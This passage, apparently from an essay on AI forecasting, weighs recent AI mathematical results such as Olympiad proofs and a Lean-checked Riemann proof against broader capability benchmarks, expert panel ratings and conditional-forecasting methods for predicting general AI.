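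The Olympiad may be better evidence of general ability than the Riemann proof, although the mathematics was far easier. OpenAI's and Google's models wrote their five correct proofs in ordinary language, which no software could check automatically, whereas Lean can reject every mistake in a proof like Alpöge's. Epoch AI considers the Olympiad models' reliability relevant to any field where results are hard to verify but people "know it when they see it". An OpenAI researcher also claimed that the company's model recognised that it didn't have the answer to problem 6, an ability that would be useful in almost any job.

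Broader measures of AI ability show no jump comparable to the one in mathematics. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In its September 2026 analysis, the best score had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, but the index can't yet include the unreleased models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The four that failed were about radiologists, programming, agents joining the workforce and an AI smarter than any human. This fits the view that AI's mathematical ability is ahead of its other abilities, but five high-profile predictions are a very small sample.

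Experts' views of AI's overall importance also changed little before autumn 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The mean rating among experts who answered in both the first and eighth rounds rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

How far the Riemann proof should move a forecast of general AI depends on how much more likely the proof was in a world where general AI arrives by the forecast date than in one where it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gave even odds to general AI by October 2032. If a proof in 2026 was twice as likely in a world where general AI arrives by then, the odds become 2:1 and the probability rises to 67%. If AI progress in mathematics is unrelated to progress toward general AI, the proof was equally likely in both worlds and the forecast should stay at 50%.

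Nobody has a good estimate of that ratio. Making one would require conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Prediction markets seldom offer these, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition fails. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions and will answer conditional ones on request. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on the conditional questions, and the experts interviewed thought the AI forecasters were still behind the top superforecasters.
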